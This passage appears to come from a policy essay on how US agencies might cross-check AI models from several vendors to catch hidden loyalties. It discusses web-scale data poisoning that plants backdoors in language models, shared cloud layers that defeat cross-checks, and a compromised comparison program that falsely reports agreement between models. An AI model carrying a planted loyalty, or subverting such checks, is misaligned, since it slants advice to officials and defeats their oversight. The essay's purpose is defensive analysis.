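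These studies measure unintended errors, so they don't show how likely two vendors' models are to share a hidden loyalty, which someone would have to plant in both. Similarity between models without a planted loyalty may even make cross-checks more useful, because their answers will differ less often and a planted bias will stand out more.

But an attacker might not need access to either company, because vendors train on much of the same public text. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 altered documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when it was given a certain phrase, which is much simpler than a secret loyalty. But documents like these on the open web could enter several vendors' training data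 at once. Pressure from a government could also affect several vendors, as it did over the any-lawful-use term.

### Shared clouds and integrators

Models from different companies may also run on the same machines. USAi gets both OpenAI's and xAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, so an agency that used ChatGPT to check Grok on USAi would rely on Microsoft for both answers. The military has a similar problem with Maven, where Palantir's software selects the documents that every model receives.

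A small risk in a shared layer can outweigh the benefit of a second model. Suppose, in the invented example, that both models run on one cloud and a plotter has a 2% chance of controlling it. The chance that a harmful action gets past the cross-check rises from 0.25% to about 2.2%, nearly nine times as much. Adding a third and fourth model on the same cloud could not bring it below 2%, and moving one of the two models to a different host would reduce it far more.

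The department had awarded $9 billion in cloud contracts to Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to a summary of the competition bill from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. But an agency with access to all four clouds may be able to use only one of them for a particular system, as NAVSEA found.

Chips are a less urgent concern because a shortage would delay both vendors' next models but would not stop the copies already in use. It would also be extremely difficult to alter a chip so that it slanted a model's political advice.

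Cross-checking adds another shared layer, the program that compares the models' answers. Someone who controlled this program could make it report that the models agreed when they didn't. The agency would need to run the program separately from both models, under different staff, and keep the original answers so that an inspector could repeat the comparison.

### Expense, attack surface and integration

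The cost of a second vendor depends on how an agency uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic require no minimum purchase from civilian agencies, so keeping a second vendor as an unused backup costs almost nothing. Using both vendors to cross-check a task roughly doubles its usage charges, which is a good reason to limit cross-checking to decisions such as targeting, arrests and access to weapons.

Staff time probably costs more than the models. If four vendors each release a new version every three months, testers have 16 versions a year to examine, and the House text would have them aim to finish each in 30 days. Testers who could examine two vendors' models properly might examine four badly. Staff also have to investigate disagreements between models. If an office ran 1,000 cross-checks a day and two models without hidden loyalties disagreed on 3% of them, staff would have 30 cases to review every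 day, and a hidden loyalty that appeared once a month would be one case in about 900. They would soon stop reading carefully unless software sorted the cases by subject and showed, for instance, that one model kept losing reports about the same general.

Toh and Mullins argue that the government should accept some inefficiency and upfront cost to rebuild its own expertise. They are mainly concerned with the military's dependence on technology companies in general, but their argument also applies to requirements to use several AI vendors. Even with several vendors under contract, an agency can't tell whether its standby model works unless it has engineers who understand both that model and the one it normally uses.

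The security objection is harder to answer, because every additional vendor brings more employees, software and connections that an intruder could exploit. Secrets are less safe with two vendors than with one if both receive the same files, since either could leak them. In the invented example, sharing a file with all four vendors instead of one would raise the chance of exposing it to a compromised company from 5% to 18.5%. Running the models on machines the vendors can't reach removes much of this risk. An agency that has to send its data to the vendors' own servers should probably use a second vendor only where a wrong action would do more harm than a leak.

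Agencies also lose some performance if they avoid features that only one company offers. NAVSEA credited Microsoft's built-in services with the speed and responsiveness that its ships and shore stations needed. An interface designed to work with every language model may leave out the best tools of each. An agency can avoid some of this loss by keeping its data, test questions and records in open formats, and by letting staff use a vendor's special features only for work that could stop for a few weeks. For systems that a plotter would want to control, the ability to switch vendors is worth somewhat slower service.
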